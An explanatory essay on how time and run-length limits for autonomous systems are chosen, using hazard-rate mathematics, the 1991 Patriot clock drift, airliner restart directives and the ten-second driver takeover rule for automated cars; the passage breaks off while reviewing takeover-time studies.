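# How time and length limits on autonomous systems are chosen, and what they show about safety

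## What operational limits are and how their numbers are set

An operational limit is a rule that stops or interrupts a system, or hands over control of it, when a measured quantity reaches a set value. Engineers, companies and regulators apply such rules to autonomous systems, which are machines and programs that act for some time without a person directing each step. Microsoft once ended conversations with its Bing chatbot after five turns, each made up of one user message and the reply. Other rules give a driver ten seconds to take back control of an automated car, require an AI companion app to remind its user after two hours to take a break, or require airlines to restart an aircraft's computers after a set period of continuous power. The quantity is usually time or length because clocks and counters are cheap and people rarely dispute their readings.

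A time or length limit is easy to state and obey, and people readily take compliance as a sign of safety. Whether it is depends on where the number came from and how the chance of failure changes as the system runs.

Suppose a gas heater in a closed workshop has a timer that cuts off the gas after one hour. The cut-off is the operational limit, and one hour is its threshold, the value at which the limit takes effect. The danger is carbon monoxide, which the timer does not measure. It measures burning time, which is a proxy measure, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the danger. Suppose also that on a still day the carbon monoxide takes three hours to reach a concentration at which people pass out. That point is a safety boundary, where the chance or severity of harm changes sharply. The two hours between the threshold and the boundary are the safety margin.

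This margin applies only to that workshop. In a room half the size, the gas builds up about twice as fast, so the boundary comes after an hour and a half and the same timer setting leaves a margin of only thirty minutes.

Another problem is that restarting a timer may not reset the system. A reset is a restart that returns a system to its initial state, such as a reboot or a cleared conversation, and a session is one continuous stretch of operation from start to stop or reset. Opening the workshop doors until the air is clean is a reset. Pressing the heater's button only restarts the timer, so a person who runs the heater for three one-hour periods with the doors shut breathes much the same air as someone who runs it for three hours straight.

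### Four routes to a number

People set limits by calculating them from a known failure mechanism, fitting them to data on failures, basing them on normal use, or taking them from precedent or negotiation. Many limits combine these methods, but distinguishing them helps because each justifies a different conclusion.

Engineers can calculate a limit only when they know how fast the mechanism that causes the failure progresses. The clock in the Patriot air-defence battery that failed in 1991, for example, drifted by a fixed amount every hour. If a system with such a clock stops working once the error reaches a known size, dividing that size by the hourly drift gives the run time at which the system fails (the elapsed time since it started or was last reset). A limit well below that point leaves a safety margin whose size an engineer can state. However, the calculation covers only that one mechanism,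 and it is only as accurate as the constants used in it.

An example in NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, shows how much the constants matter. Manufacturers test electronic parts at high temperature so that they fail sooner, then use the Arrhenius equation to convert the result to ordinary temperatures. The equation's most important constant is the activation energy of the process that destroys the part. Between 25°C and 125°C, the conversion factor is 133 if the activation energy is 0.5 electronvolts and 17,597 if it is 1.0, and both values lie within the range that NIST calls typical. A part that survives 100 hours at 125°C would last about a year and a half at 25°C if the lower value is right and about two centuries if the higher one is.

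When nobody understands a failure mechanism well enough to calculate a limit from it, analysts can fit a curve to observed failures. NIST gives the example of a fuel pump, where about 30% of pumps fail within five years of driving at 800 hours a year. The maker can use the fitted curve to find a replacement age for any failure rate it will accept. If it accepts that 5% of pumps fail before replacement, the age is roughly 1,100 hours, and if it accepts 10%, the age is 1,800 hours. The curve is smooth, with no abrupt change in the pump at either age, so somebody has to choose the acceptable failure rate to set the limit.

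Some industries state that tolerance as a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give two examples. US aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

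Fitting also requires failures, and safe systems produce few of them. The precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures, not the number of units tested, so NIST considers a test in which 5 of 10 units fail more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. If there are no failures, the data give only an upper bound on the chance of failure. After 300 one-hour sessions without a failure, for example, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 1% per session.

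A designer who has neither a known failure mechanism nor a record of failures can still base a limit on how people use the system. If nearly all sessions end within forty minutes, a one-hour limit will interrupt few users and keep the system in a range where it has already run with few complaints. Those are decent reasons for picking a number, and a company may have no others in the week after a launch. But they don't show whether the system is safe to run for longer than an hour. This method also raises the limit if users shift to longer sessions, even when the system is no safer than before.

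The remaining numbers come from precedent or negotiation. A regulator copies a figure from an older rule or settles on one between parties who want different ones. The reasons for using such a number are mostly institutional. Everybody knows it, inspectors can enforce it, and competitors face the same one. Fixing the figure in advance also helps because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that whatever risk they found is acceptable. None of these reasons concerns the hazard itself. The original technical reasons for a borrowed number still apply only if the same mechanism is at work in the new setting, and the borrower has to show that it is.

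The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computation spent on training as a proxy for risk. The law presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities", and so classes it as posing systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps (European Commission, *Article 51*). Crossing this threshold triggers legal duties but does not stop the model from running. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, so legislators based it on the state of the industry and not on an amount of computation at which harm begins.

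*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) calls the training threshold of 10^25 operations, and the tenfold higher one in a 2023 US executive order, "arbitrary". That criticism is fair if the thresholds are meant to measure danger, but less fair if they are meant only to select models for closer scrutiny. Koessler and colleagues also call training computation "a very imperfect proxy for risk", yet they defend it as a first filter because developers can measure it and even forecast it early in a model's development. In their scheme, capability thresholds, based on what a model can do in tests, should then trigger safety measures. Risk thresholds come closest to what matters, but estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues would use them only to help set the capability thresholds, not as the sole basis for any decision.

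*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that safety-critical industries set their criteria as severity times likelihood, while developers of the most capable AI models mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy. Koessler and colleagues add that when these developers model risk, they seem to ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and to neglect how likely that is, which can make a threshold too strict, because other things may prevent the harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) therefore argues for thresholds "rooted in measurable probabilities and connected to harms". But risk estimates are unreliable, and a threshold based on them rewards a company for estimating low. A count of hours or turns is much harder to manipulate. Like training computation, though, it is easy to measure and only distantly related to harm, so it is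 a reasonable trigger for a closer look but a weak basis for calling a system safe.

### How the hazard rate changes with session age

Whether a limit on time or length makes sessions safer depends on how the hazard rate changes as a session goes on. The hazard rate is the chance of failure in the next short interval, given that none has happened so far. Ending sessions early removes the most dangerous part if the rate rises over the session, and the safest part if it falls.

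Reliability engineers often describe this with the Weibull survival function, which gives the probability S(t) that a session passes age t without failing:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ is a time scale, the age by which about 63% of sessions have failed. The shape κ (kappa) determines the direction of the hazard rate, which works out as

h(t) = (κ/λ) · (t/λ)^(κ−1)

When κ is above 1, the exponent κ−1 is positive and the hazard rate rises with age, as it does with worn bearings, leaking memory and accumulating rounding errors. When κ equals 1, t drops out of the formula and the hazard rate stays at 1/λ. NIST mentions cosmic rays as a source of such failures, since their arrival doesn't depend on how long a chip has been on. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the median remaining life is then the same at every age, as with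 a radioactive atom, so a session that has run for a week is as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has just started. When κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls, either because defective units fail early or because starting up is the risky part, so a session that has lasted a while is less likely to fail in the next hour than a new one.

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of failing in its first hour and is needed for 24 hours. It can run for one 24-hour session or for 24 one-hour sessions with a full reset before each. Since S(1) = 0.99, the formula simplifies to S(t) = 0.99^(t^κ), with t in hours. The system survives the single long session with probability 0.99^(24^κ). It survives each short session with probability 0.99 whatever κ is, so it survives all 24 with probability 0.99^24, or 78.6%, and the chance of at least one failure is 21.4%.

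| κ | Hazard rate | Chance of failing in hour 24, given survival to then | At least one failure: one 24-hour session | At least one failure: 24 one-hour sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | rises | 38% | 99.7% | 21.4% |
| 1 | constant | 1% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 0.5 | falls | 0.1% | 4.8% | 21.4% |

The same one-hour limit can therefore reduce the risk of failure from near certainty to about one in five, leave it unchanged, or more than quadruple it. An operator who knows only that the first hour carries a 1% risk cannot tell which of these effects the limit will have.

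Even when a rising hazard makes short sessions safer, the threshold is not a boundary between safe and unsafe lengths. With κ still at 2, dividing the 24 hours into two sessions of 12 hours gives a 94.5% chance of failure, four of 6 hours give 76.5%, and 48 of half an hour give 11.4%. The risk falls steadily as sessions get shorter, and no length stands out. Choosing one hour over two, or over half an hour, depends on how much risk is tolerated and how burdensome each reset is.

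A true boundary between safe and unsafe operation has a different mathematical form. NIST describes a version of the Weibull distribution with a waiting time before which no failure can occur, and suggests that knowledge of the waiting time might come from the physics of the failure. A limit set just below that time would mark almost exactly where failure becomes possible, as people usually imagine limits do.

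κ also changes over the life of a real system. NIST reports that the hazard rate of most products follows a bathtub-shaped curve. It is high but falling for the first weeks or months, flat for most of the useful life, and rising as parts wear out. A reset during the wear-out phase helps if it restores the system, but a reset during the early phase can return the system to the steep part of the curve.

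The figures in the table all assume a complete reset. NIST notes that a repaired system may be as good as new, better, or worse, and the same is true of a restarted one. A system that reboots with its disk still full, or a model that starts a new chat with its stored notes on the user, begins at an age above zero. If the hazard rate rises with that age, the split sessions do worse than 21.4%. The reset may also add risk, for instance because a system gives no protection while it restarts.

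A falling hazard rate can also mislead because it can appear in the records even when no session's own hazard rate changes. Suppose one session in ten starts with a corrupt setting and then has a 10% chance of failing each hour, while the other nine never fail. The recorded hourly failure rate drops from 1% in the first hour to about 0.1% in the twenty-fourth, much as it does for κ = 0.5, because the bad sessions drop out and the good ones remain. The effect of a time limit depends on where the bad setting comes from. If each restart has a new one-in-ten chance of the bad setting, one 24-hour session has a 9.2% chance of failing, while 24 one-hour sessions have a 21.4% chance of at least one failure. If the fault is in the device and survives restarts, the chance is 9.2% either way and the limit makes no difference. Analysts disagree about whether results for AI agents, which are models that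 use tools in a loop to pursue a goal, show a hazard that falls within each task. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), interprets the results as a falling hazard. Zhao, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), proves that a mix of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curves even if the hazard within each task were constant or rising.

### What keeping to a limit proves

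People use limits to support three claims about safety, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

One is that the limit caps exposure. If the heater's timer works, no session burns gas for more than an hour, so any harm that grows with burning time is capped for each session. This can be proved from logs. But the cap doesn't apply to the whole day unless another rule restricts how soon and how often the user may restart the heater. The 24 one-hour sessions in the worked example still add up to 24 hours of operation.

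A limit also forces a check. The system stops or hands over at a known moment, which gives a person or another program an opportunity to look at it. Logs can be used to prove that this opportunity arose. The check's value depends on whether it can detect the fault and whether anyone does it attentively. Someone who gets up to restart the heater may notice a headache and open the door, or may press the button and sit down again. Such a check can be valuable even when the threshold is arbitrary, just as a night watchman's round is useful whether it happens every fifty minutes or every seventy.

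The third claim is that risk is acceptable up to the limit and much greater beyond it. No record of compliance can establish this. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 sessions under a one-hour limit, stops every one on time and counts 100 failures. Every row of the table assumes a 1% chance of failure in the first hour, so the count fits all of them equally well, whether the second hour is far more dangerous than the first, just as dangerous or safer. Statisticians call such data censored because observation stops, in this case at the limit, before the events of interest could occur.

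An operator who recorded the minute of each failure would have some of the information that the count leaves out. Of the 100 failures, about 6 would fall in the first quarter of an hour if κ were 2, about 25 if it were 1 and about 50 if it were 0.5, so the operator could tell whether the hazard rose or fell during the hour. Projecting that pattern into the second hour assumes that the curve keeps its shape, but the shape would change at a safety boundary. To find out whether there is a boundary in the second hour, somebody has to understand the failure mechanism well enough to calculate it, or let sessions run past the hour in a test where a failure hurts nobody.

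## Run-time limits that can be calculated: the Patriot battery and airliner restarts

Some software faults appear after a system has run for a fixed time, which anyone who knows the mechanism can calculate. The US Army had the data for such a calculation two weeks before a Patriot air-defence battery failed in Saudi Arabia in 1991, but never told crews how long they could safely run the system. Aviation regulators have since found such faults in airliners and ordered airlines to restart the aircraft at set intervals.

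### How the Patriot's clock drifted

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, and no Patriot fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

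A Patriot radar starts by searching its whole beam. When it detects an object that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will appear next. The computer then processes only the echoes from a limited area around that point, known as the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud, and the battery can fire. But if the gate is in the wrong place, the computer filters out the real missile.

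The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second since its last restart. To make a prediction, it had to convert this count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001100..., with the pattern 0011 repeating forever. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to drop the rest. GAO does not give the stored value, but all the clock errors it lists match a cut after 23 binary places, which would leave one bit for the sign.

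The drift follows from that cut:

- The stored value is 838,860/2^23, or about 0.0999999046, so each tick loses about 9.5 × 10^-8 seconds.
- An hour contains 36,000 ticks, so the clock falls behind by about 0.0034 seconds an hour.
- After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, it is 0.34 seconds behind. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time.

The first three columns below are from GAO. The last column scales an Israeli measurement, a 20% shift after 8 hours, in proportion to run time.

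| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) | Shift as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50% or more. This puts the safety boundary at about 20 hours. The metre figures are less certain, because they imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second, while GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 mph, or about 1,680 metres per second. The 20-hour estimate comes from the percentages, so this discrepancy does not affect it.

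A Patriot battery becomes less likely to track a Scud even before it reaches the limit of about 20 hours, after which it cannot track one at all. The chance of tracking a missile is highest when the missile is in the centre of the gate, so a battery that has run for 15 hours already performs worse than one that has just restarted.

### What the Army knew before the attack

The Project Office received the Israeli data on 11 February. Israeli commanders had used external data recorders on their Patriots, while US commanders had decided against them for fear that a recorder might shut the system down. The office confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming. GAO notes that the message did not specify how long "very long" was.

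GAO found that the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, and attributes the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. The tape was in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, according to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991).

Army officials told GAO that they had thought the Israeli experience was atypical and had assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The assumption made some sense because the Army had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, however, batteries stayed in permanent positions.

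The new targets were also faster, and the shift is proportional to the target's speed. The original targets flew at up to about 1,500 mph. At that speed, a gate of the same size would have taken about 50 hours to shift by half. The new mission therefore lengthened the runs and also made the system reach its limit much sooner.

The Army did not calculate how long a Patriot battery could run before it became unable to track a Scud, though the calculation is short. A shift of 20% in 8 hours is 2.5% an hour, so the shift would reach 50%, the point at which tracking fails, after 20 hours. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. If the warning of 21 February had told crews to restart every 8 hours, a crew would have restarted 12 times in 100 hours and lost at most 18 minutes of cover. Alpha Battery, which was protecting the air base at Dhahran, instead ran for about 100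 hours without a restart, so it could not have tracked a Scud for roughly the last 80.

An instruction sent promptly would also have reached the crew in time. If the battery had been running for about 100 hours when the Scud arrived, the crew had last restarted it around 21 February, the day of the warning, so the instruction would have come near the start of the run.

With a stated limit, the crew would have known how long they could run the system before restarting it. Switching off a radar in a war is obviously risky, even for 90 seconds, and a crew that knows only that "very long" runs are bad has little reason to take that risk. A limit would still not have guaranteed an interception, because a battery can track a missile and still miss it.

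The mechanism does not require an 8-hour limit, though. A 19-hour limit would also have been below the boundary and needed only 5 restarts in 100 hours. But the gate would have shifted by almost half by the end of each run, and a missile 10% faster than those in the Israeli data would have fallen outside it. With an 8-hour limit, the battery could have coped with missiles up to two and a half times as fast as those in the data. The Army also had a measurement for 8 hours, so it would not have had to extrapolate. These are good reasons to prefer the shorter limit, but they concern how much uncertainty to allow for and how many interruptions to accept.

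The corrected software compensated for the clock error, which allowed longer runs. After the war, according to GAO, the Army also ran an endurance test to check that long run times did not cause other problems. This test was necessary because the 20-hour figure accounts only for the clock error.

### Restart orders for the Boeing 787

In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch off all electrical power on each Boeing 787 at least once every 120 days. The 787 has four main generators on its engines, each with its own control unit. A software counter in each unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. If all four units started together, they would enter this mode together, so having four would give no protection. The aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power "regardless of flight phase" (FAA, Federal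 Register, 2015), and the pilots could lose control.

The FAA did not publish the size of the counter or the unit it counts in, but 248 days fits a familiar design. Mentré (2015), in *Overflow triggering AC power cut-off in Boeing 787*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, interpreted the fault as a signed integer overflow. A signed 32-bit counter can hold values up to 2^31 − 1, and the next step turns it negative. If it counts hundredths of a second, this happens after

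2^31 / 100 = 21,474,836 seconds, or about 248.55 days.

An unsigned 32-bit counter that ticks 200 times a second would overflow after exactly the same time, so the duration alone does not identify the design. For the same reason, a regulator does not need to know the design to set a restart interval.

The 120-day limit is slightly less than half the 248-day boundary, which leaves a margin of 128 days. The FAA gave no reason in the Federal Register for choosing 120. This limit allows an airline to miss one restart, do the next on time, and still stop at 240 days, about eight days before the overflow. The FAA may or may not have had this in mind.

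Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing. Avionics Today's *Boeing 787 Power Issue to Receive Software Fix* (2015) reported that, according to maintenance records, every 787 in service had already had its power turned off and on during routine maintenance. So the limit mostly made an existing practice compulsory. That was still useful because routines can change. The Army had also relied on normal use to keep Patriot batteries from running too long, and normal use had changed.

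A year later, a different fault on the same aircraft led to a much smaller margin. Boeing had found that each of the three flight control modules would reset after 22 days of continuous power. If all three reset at once, the control surfaces could briefly stop responding to the pilots. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016) required a restart at least every 21 days. The margin was one day, or about 5% of the 22-day boundary, and again the FAA gave no reason for it.

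The FAA also did not explain the 22-day figure. The obvious candidate, a signed 32-bit counter of milliseconds, would overflow after 24.9 days. An outsider who assumed this cause and allowed 24 days between restarts would have set the limit two days too late.

The time limit for the third 787 fault is less certain. The aircraft's common core system, a shared computer and network platform, carries flight-critical data such as airspeed and altitude, and checks whether messages are too old to use. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) reports that this check may be lost after 51 days of continuous power. Losing it would not normally cause an accident by itself. But if a network switch also failed, both pilots could see the wrong airspeed with no indication of a fault, and could lose the stall or overspeed warning.

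The FAA order required airlines to restart the aircraft at the interval given in a Boeing service bulletin but did not state that interval, so the margin cannot be calculated from the order alone. The boundary is also unclear. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020), a notice to other countries' regulators, gave it as "51 days (1,000 hours)", but 1,000 hours is less than 42 days. An aircraft restarted every 45 days would be within the 51-day figure but past the 1,000-hour one.

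A researcher at the security company IOActive tried to derive the 51 days from the design of the network. *A Reverse Engineer's Perspective on the Boeing 787 '51 days' Airworthiness Directive* (2020) suggests that the fault lies in a 48-bit timestamp on each message, whose first bit is fixed at zero. The other 47 bits would run out after 51 days if the clock ticked at about 32 MHz, close to the 33 MHz of the connection between the network hardware and its host computer. At exactly 33 MHz, they would run out after 49.4 days. A 3% change in the assumed clock speed therefore shifts the limit by more than a day and a half, more than the margin in the 21-day rule. The researcher warns that he may well be wrong about the cause.

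IOActive also notes that pilots can reset the main computer cabinets from the cockpit, yet the FAA required a complete power shutdown. Its researcher infers from this that resetting the cabinets does not clear the fault. If so, an airline could log regular resets while the relevant counter kept running.

### Airbus limits with no stated margin

The Airbus A350 had a similar problem. Airlines reported that some systems had lost communication with the aircraft's data network, and analysis showed that this could happen after 149 hours of continuous power. The effects ranged from the loss of a backup to the complete loss of a function. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2017), which required a restart at least every 149 hours, leaving no stated margin below the reported boundary.

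Rounding may have left a small margin. The order's title refers to an "internal timer", and a 32-bit counter that ticked 8,000 times a second would overflow after 149.13 hours. If that is the mechanism, an aircraft restarted at 149 hours would be about eight minutes short of the fault. EASA did not publish the counter's design, so this mechanism is only a guess that fits the number.

The order also allowed 30 days for the first restart, nearly five times the 149 hours. During those 30 days, it did not prevent an A350 from crossing the boundary. However, Airbus had sent operators instructions for resetting the timer a month before, and many aircraft would have been switched off in normal use anyway.

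EASA later applied the same number to the larger A380. EASA's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2019), which revised the A380 order from October 2017, says that events "on an Airbus aeroplane" prompted it and that analysis found the same 149-hour fault. That analysis gave EASA a technical reason to reuse the number.

These restart rules were temporary measures until the manufacturers could correct the software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the 787's 120-day restarts with a requirement to install new generator software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the 21-day restarts with a requirement to install new flight control software. EASA's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2018), a revision that took effect in July 2019, let A350 operators stop the 149-hour restarts once they had updated the aircraft,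 and the revised A380 order contained a similar exemption.

### What the safety margin has to cover

| System | Reported boundary | Longest run allowed | Stated margin | Margin as share of boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot range gate | about 20 hours | none stated | none | none |
| 787 generator controls | 248 days | 120 days | 128 days | 52% |
| 787 flight control modules | 22 days | 21 days | 1 day | 5% |
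| A350 and A380 data network | 149 hours | 149 hours | 0 | 0% |

In each of the airliner cases here, a known fault sets the maximum safe run time. Cost or convenience could not justify a 787 generator rule that allowed 250 days, because that exceeds the maximum. But the regulators chose limits ranging from roughly half the maximum to the maximum itself, and their orders do not explain the differences.

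Part of a margin has to cover uncertainty about the boundary. For a counter, that part can be very small, because it overflows at the same value every time and even a mediocre electronic clock gains or loses only a few minutes in 22 days. If the 22-day figure is accurate, one day is plenty to cover this uncertainty. The Patriot needed a larger margin because its boundary moved with the speed of the incoming missile, which the crew could not control.

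The rest of the margin has to allow for human error. Mechanics miss tasks, and records can be wrong about when an aircraft last lost power. A one-day margin is enough if a restart is a few hours late, but the 128-day margin also covers a restart that was missed entirely. The Airbus orders have no margin for a late or missed restart beyond whatever the rounding provides.

The severity of the failure might explain some of the difference. Losing all alternating-current power is worse than losing one function on a data network, so a regulator could reasonably require a larger margin before it. But a brief loss of control over a 787's flight surfaces is also serious, and the FAA left a margin of only one day before that failure.

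Cost does not explain that choice very well either. The FAA estimated that a restart takes one hour of work and costs $85, so restarting every 21 days costs about $1,500 a year for each aircraft. Restarting every 11 days would have cost about $1,300 more a year and given the flight control modules a margin of half the boundary, as the generator controls had. These figures cover only labour, and an airline may lose much more if it has to keep an aircraft on the ground. Whether the larger margin is worth the cost depends on how often airlines miss restarts and how bad a missed one would be, and neither can be calculated from the counter.

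## The ten seconds a driver gets to take back control

Aviation regulators could set restart intervals close to the point of failure because a counter overflows at the same value every time, but the time drivers need to take back control from an automated car varies. On a motorway, one driver may be ready in two seconds and another in fifteen, and the same driver may need longer after reading than after looking out of the window. The UN regulation for these cars still gives every driver ten seconds.

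### What happens after a transition demand

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without input from the driver. They may operate only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When a system reaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, a signal to the driver to take over.

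The demand starts with a visual warning and either a sound or something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. The car must suspend any entertainment the driver is using on its own screens. The warning has to escalate within four seconds. If the driver still does not take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over while the car is slowing. Otherwise, the system switches off once the car has stopped and stays off until somebody restarts the engine.

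The car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take back control, and nothing fails when that time runs out. The car keeps driving during the wait and must still avoid collisions. A manufacturer may program a longer wait, but the car may cut the wait short only after a severe failure, such as a loss of braking.

Waiting for the driver and stopping the car are both risky. The UK government's *Annex B revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS* notes that a car stopping in its lane endangers vehicles approaching from behind. A shorter wait would mean more cars starting to stop just as their drivers were about to respond, while a longer one would mean the system spent more time driving in conditions it cannot fully handle. Someone has to decide how to balance these risks, because ten seconds does not mark a safety boundary.

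The wait also makes sense only if the driver is awake. The car must therefore monitor signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and head movements, and must have detected at least two different signs within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. If a driver falls asleep just after passing the check and the manufacturer uses the longest intervals allowed, 55 seconds can pass before a car with a ten-second wait begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car travels almost two kilometres in that time.

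### No stated reason for ten

Ten seconds was used as an example years before the regulation. In slides apparently from a Japanese workshop in 2014, Toshiyuki Inagaki showed a driver taking over "within 10 seconds" and asked how long the time buffer should be.

In 2015, however, the UN group drafting rules for automated steering was discussing much shorter times. Japan suggested two to four seconds, depending on whether the car was on a straight road, in a curve, changing lanes or about to crash, according to *Japan proposal for ACSF automated-to-manual steering transition time requirements* (2015) on GlobalAutoRegs, an online archive of vehicle regulations. According to the archive's notes, Sweden had concerns about the numbers, the Netherlands thought they might be too low, and the car makers' international association considered four seconds sufficient. The Dutch delegate called four seconds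 "already the minimum" in a discussion recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Revised OICA-CLEPA input concerning automated steering transition demand* (2015). The group still agreed on four seconds for normal operation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary.

By 2020 the figure was ten seconds. The clause that sets it gives no reason. GlobalAutoRegs lists 70 drafting papers from 2019 and, in its *UN Regulation No. 157*, 118 from 2020. None of their titles mentions the ten seconds. If the drafters wrote down a reason, one likely place is "ALKS requirements with justifications", a Japanese paper from November 2019.

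UN drafters put square brackets around wording they have not settled. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working party on automated vehicles went through the draft's bracketed provisions in February 2020 to seek consensus, and that in March it sent the text on for a vote with the brackets removed. These accounts do not identify the bracketed provisions, so it is unclear from them whether anyone was still disputing the ten seconds.

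The drafters had research on takeovers. The papers for a June 2018 meeting, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions*, include a study of transitions from automated driving and a Korean comparison of takeover times by demographics, behaviour and strength of warning. The group may have chosen ten seconds to fit such data, or negotiated a figure everyone could accept. This matters to anyone who wants to change the rule, because new data can overturn a figure based on earlier data but have no obvious bearing on a negotiated one.

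### The same wait at 130 km/h

The original regulation capped the speed at 60 km/h, which largely confined the system to slow traffic. In September 2020 Germany proposed raising the cap to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *Supporting presentation concerning amendments on speed range and lane-change functionality* (2020) records support from the European Commission, China and several European countries. Switzerland objected that it was already revising its traffic rules around the 60 km/h limit, and Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the change either. The record does not mention the transition time. The 2022 amendment, in force since January 2023, adopted the higher cap and kept the ten seconds.

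The table shows what this means on the road if the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in ten seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance from demand to standstill | 201 m | 524 m |
| Total time from demand to standstill | 14 s | 19 s |

At 130 km/h, a car has to handle more than twice as much road on its own before the driver takes over as it does at 60. The extra distance does not by itself make ten seconds too short, because putting down a book takes as long at either speed. A limit meant to give a person time to get ready should therefore be set in seconds, not metres.

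When a handover is foreseeable, for example at a motorway exit, the regulation requires the car to demand it early enough that the car can stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. On the assumptions in the table, a car travelling at 130 km/h must make the demand at least 524 metres before the exit.

When an obstacle is unexpected, the car can ask the driver to take over only once its sensors detect it. Suppose they detect a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead. At 130 km/h, the car would reach it in five and a half seconds, so a driver who used the full ten would be far too late. The ten seconds do little to protect the people inside, who depend on the car's own braking. The regulation therefore requires the car to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system operates. From 130 km/h, this takes about 130 metres at 5 m/s², the hardest braking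 that the regulation does not class as an emergency manoeuvre.

Stopping in a lane is also more dangerous at the higher speed. The amendment therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre to try to reach a hard shoulder. It did not change the ten-second wait before the manoeuvre.

The same regulation has another time threshold whose basis anyone can check. It concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead. Suppose the automated car is closing on it at a speed of v metres per second. If 0.35 seconds pass before the brakes take effect, the gap shrinks by 0.35v. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another v²/(2 × 6) metres to match the other vehicle's speed. Dividing the sum of these distances by v gives the time to collision below which the car cannot avoid hitting the other vehicle:

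time to collision = v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The regulation requires the car to avoid a collision with another vehicle whenever the time available is longer than a threshold that rises with the closing speed. The threshold is 0.8 seconds at a closing speed of 20 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 60 km/h. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

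The formula's assumptions are explicit, so people can challenge them. When the working party discussed the amendments in February 2021, the French delegate complained that it had not covered tyre performance, which gets worse as tyres wear. If a car on poor tyres can brake at only 4 m/s², the threshold at 60 km/h rises from 1.7 to 2.4 seconds. The ten seconds can't be challenged in the same way, because nobody has said which driver, which task or what share of successful takeovers it is based on. The drafting record reflects this difference, as the papers listed from 2020 include a German one on the motivation for the cut-in requirements, a Japanese proposal for test thresholds and an industry paper on when a car can avoid the collision.

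### How long drivers take

Most studies of takeovers use driving simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and defines takeover time as the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect this input when the steering wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%.

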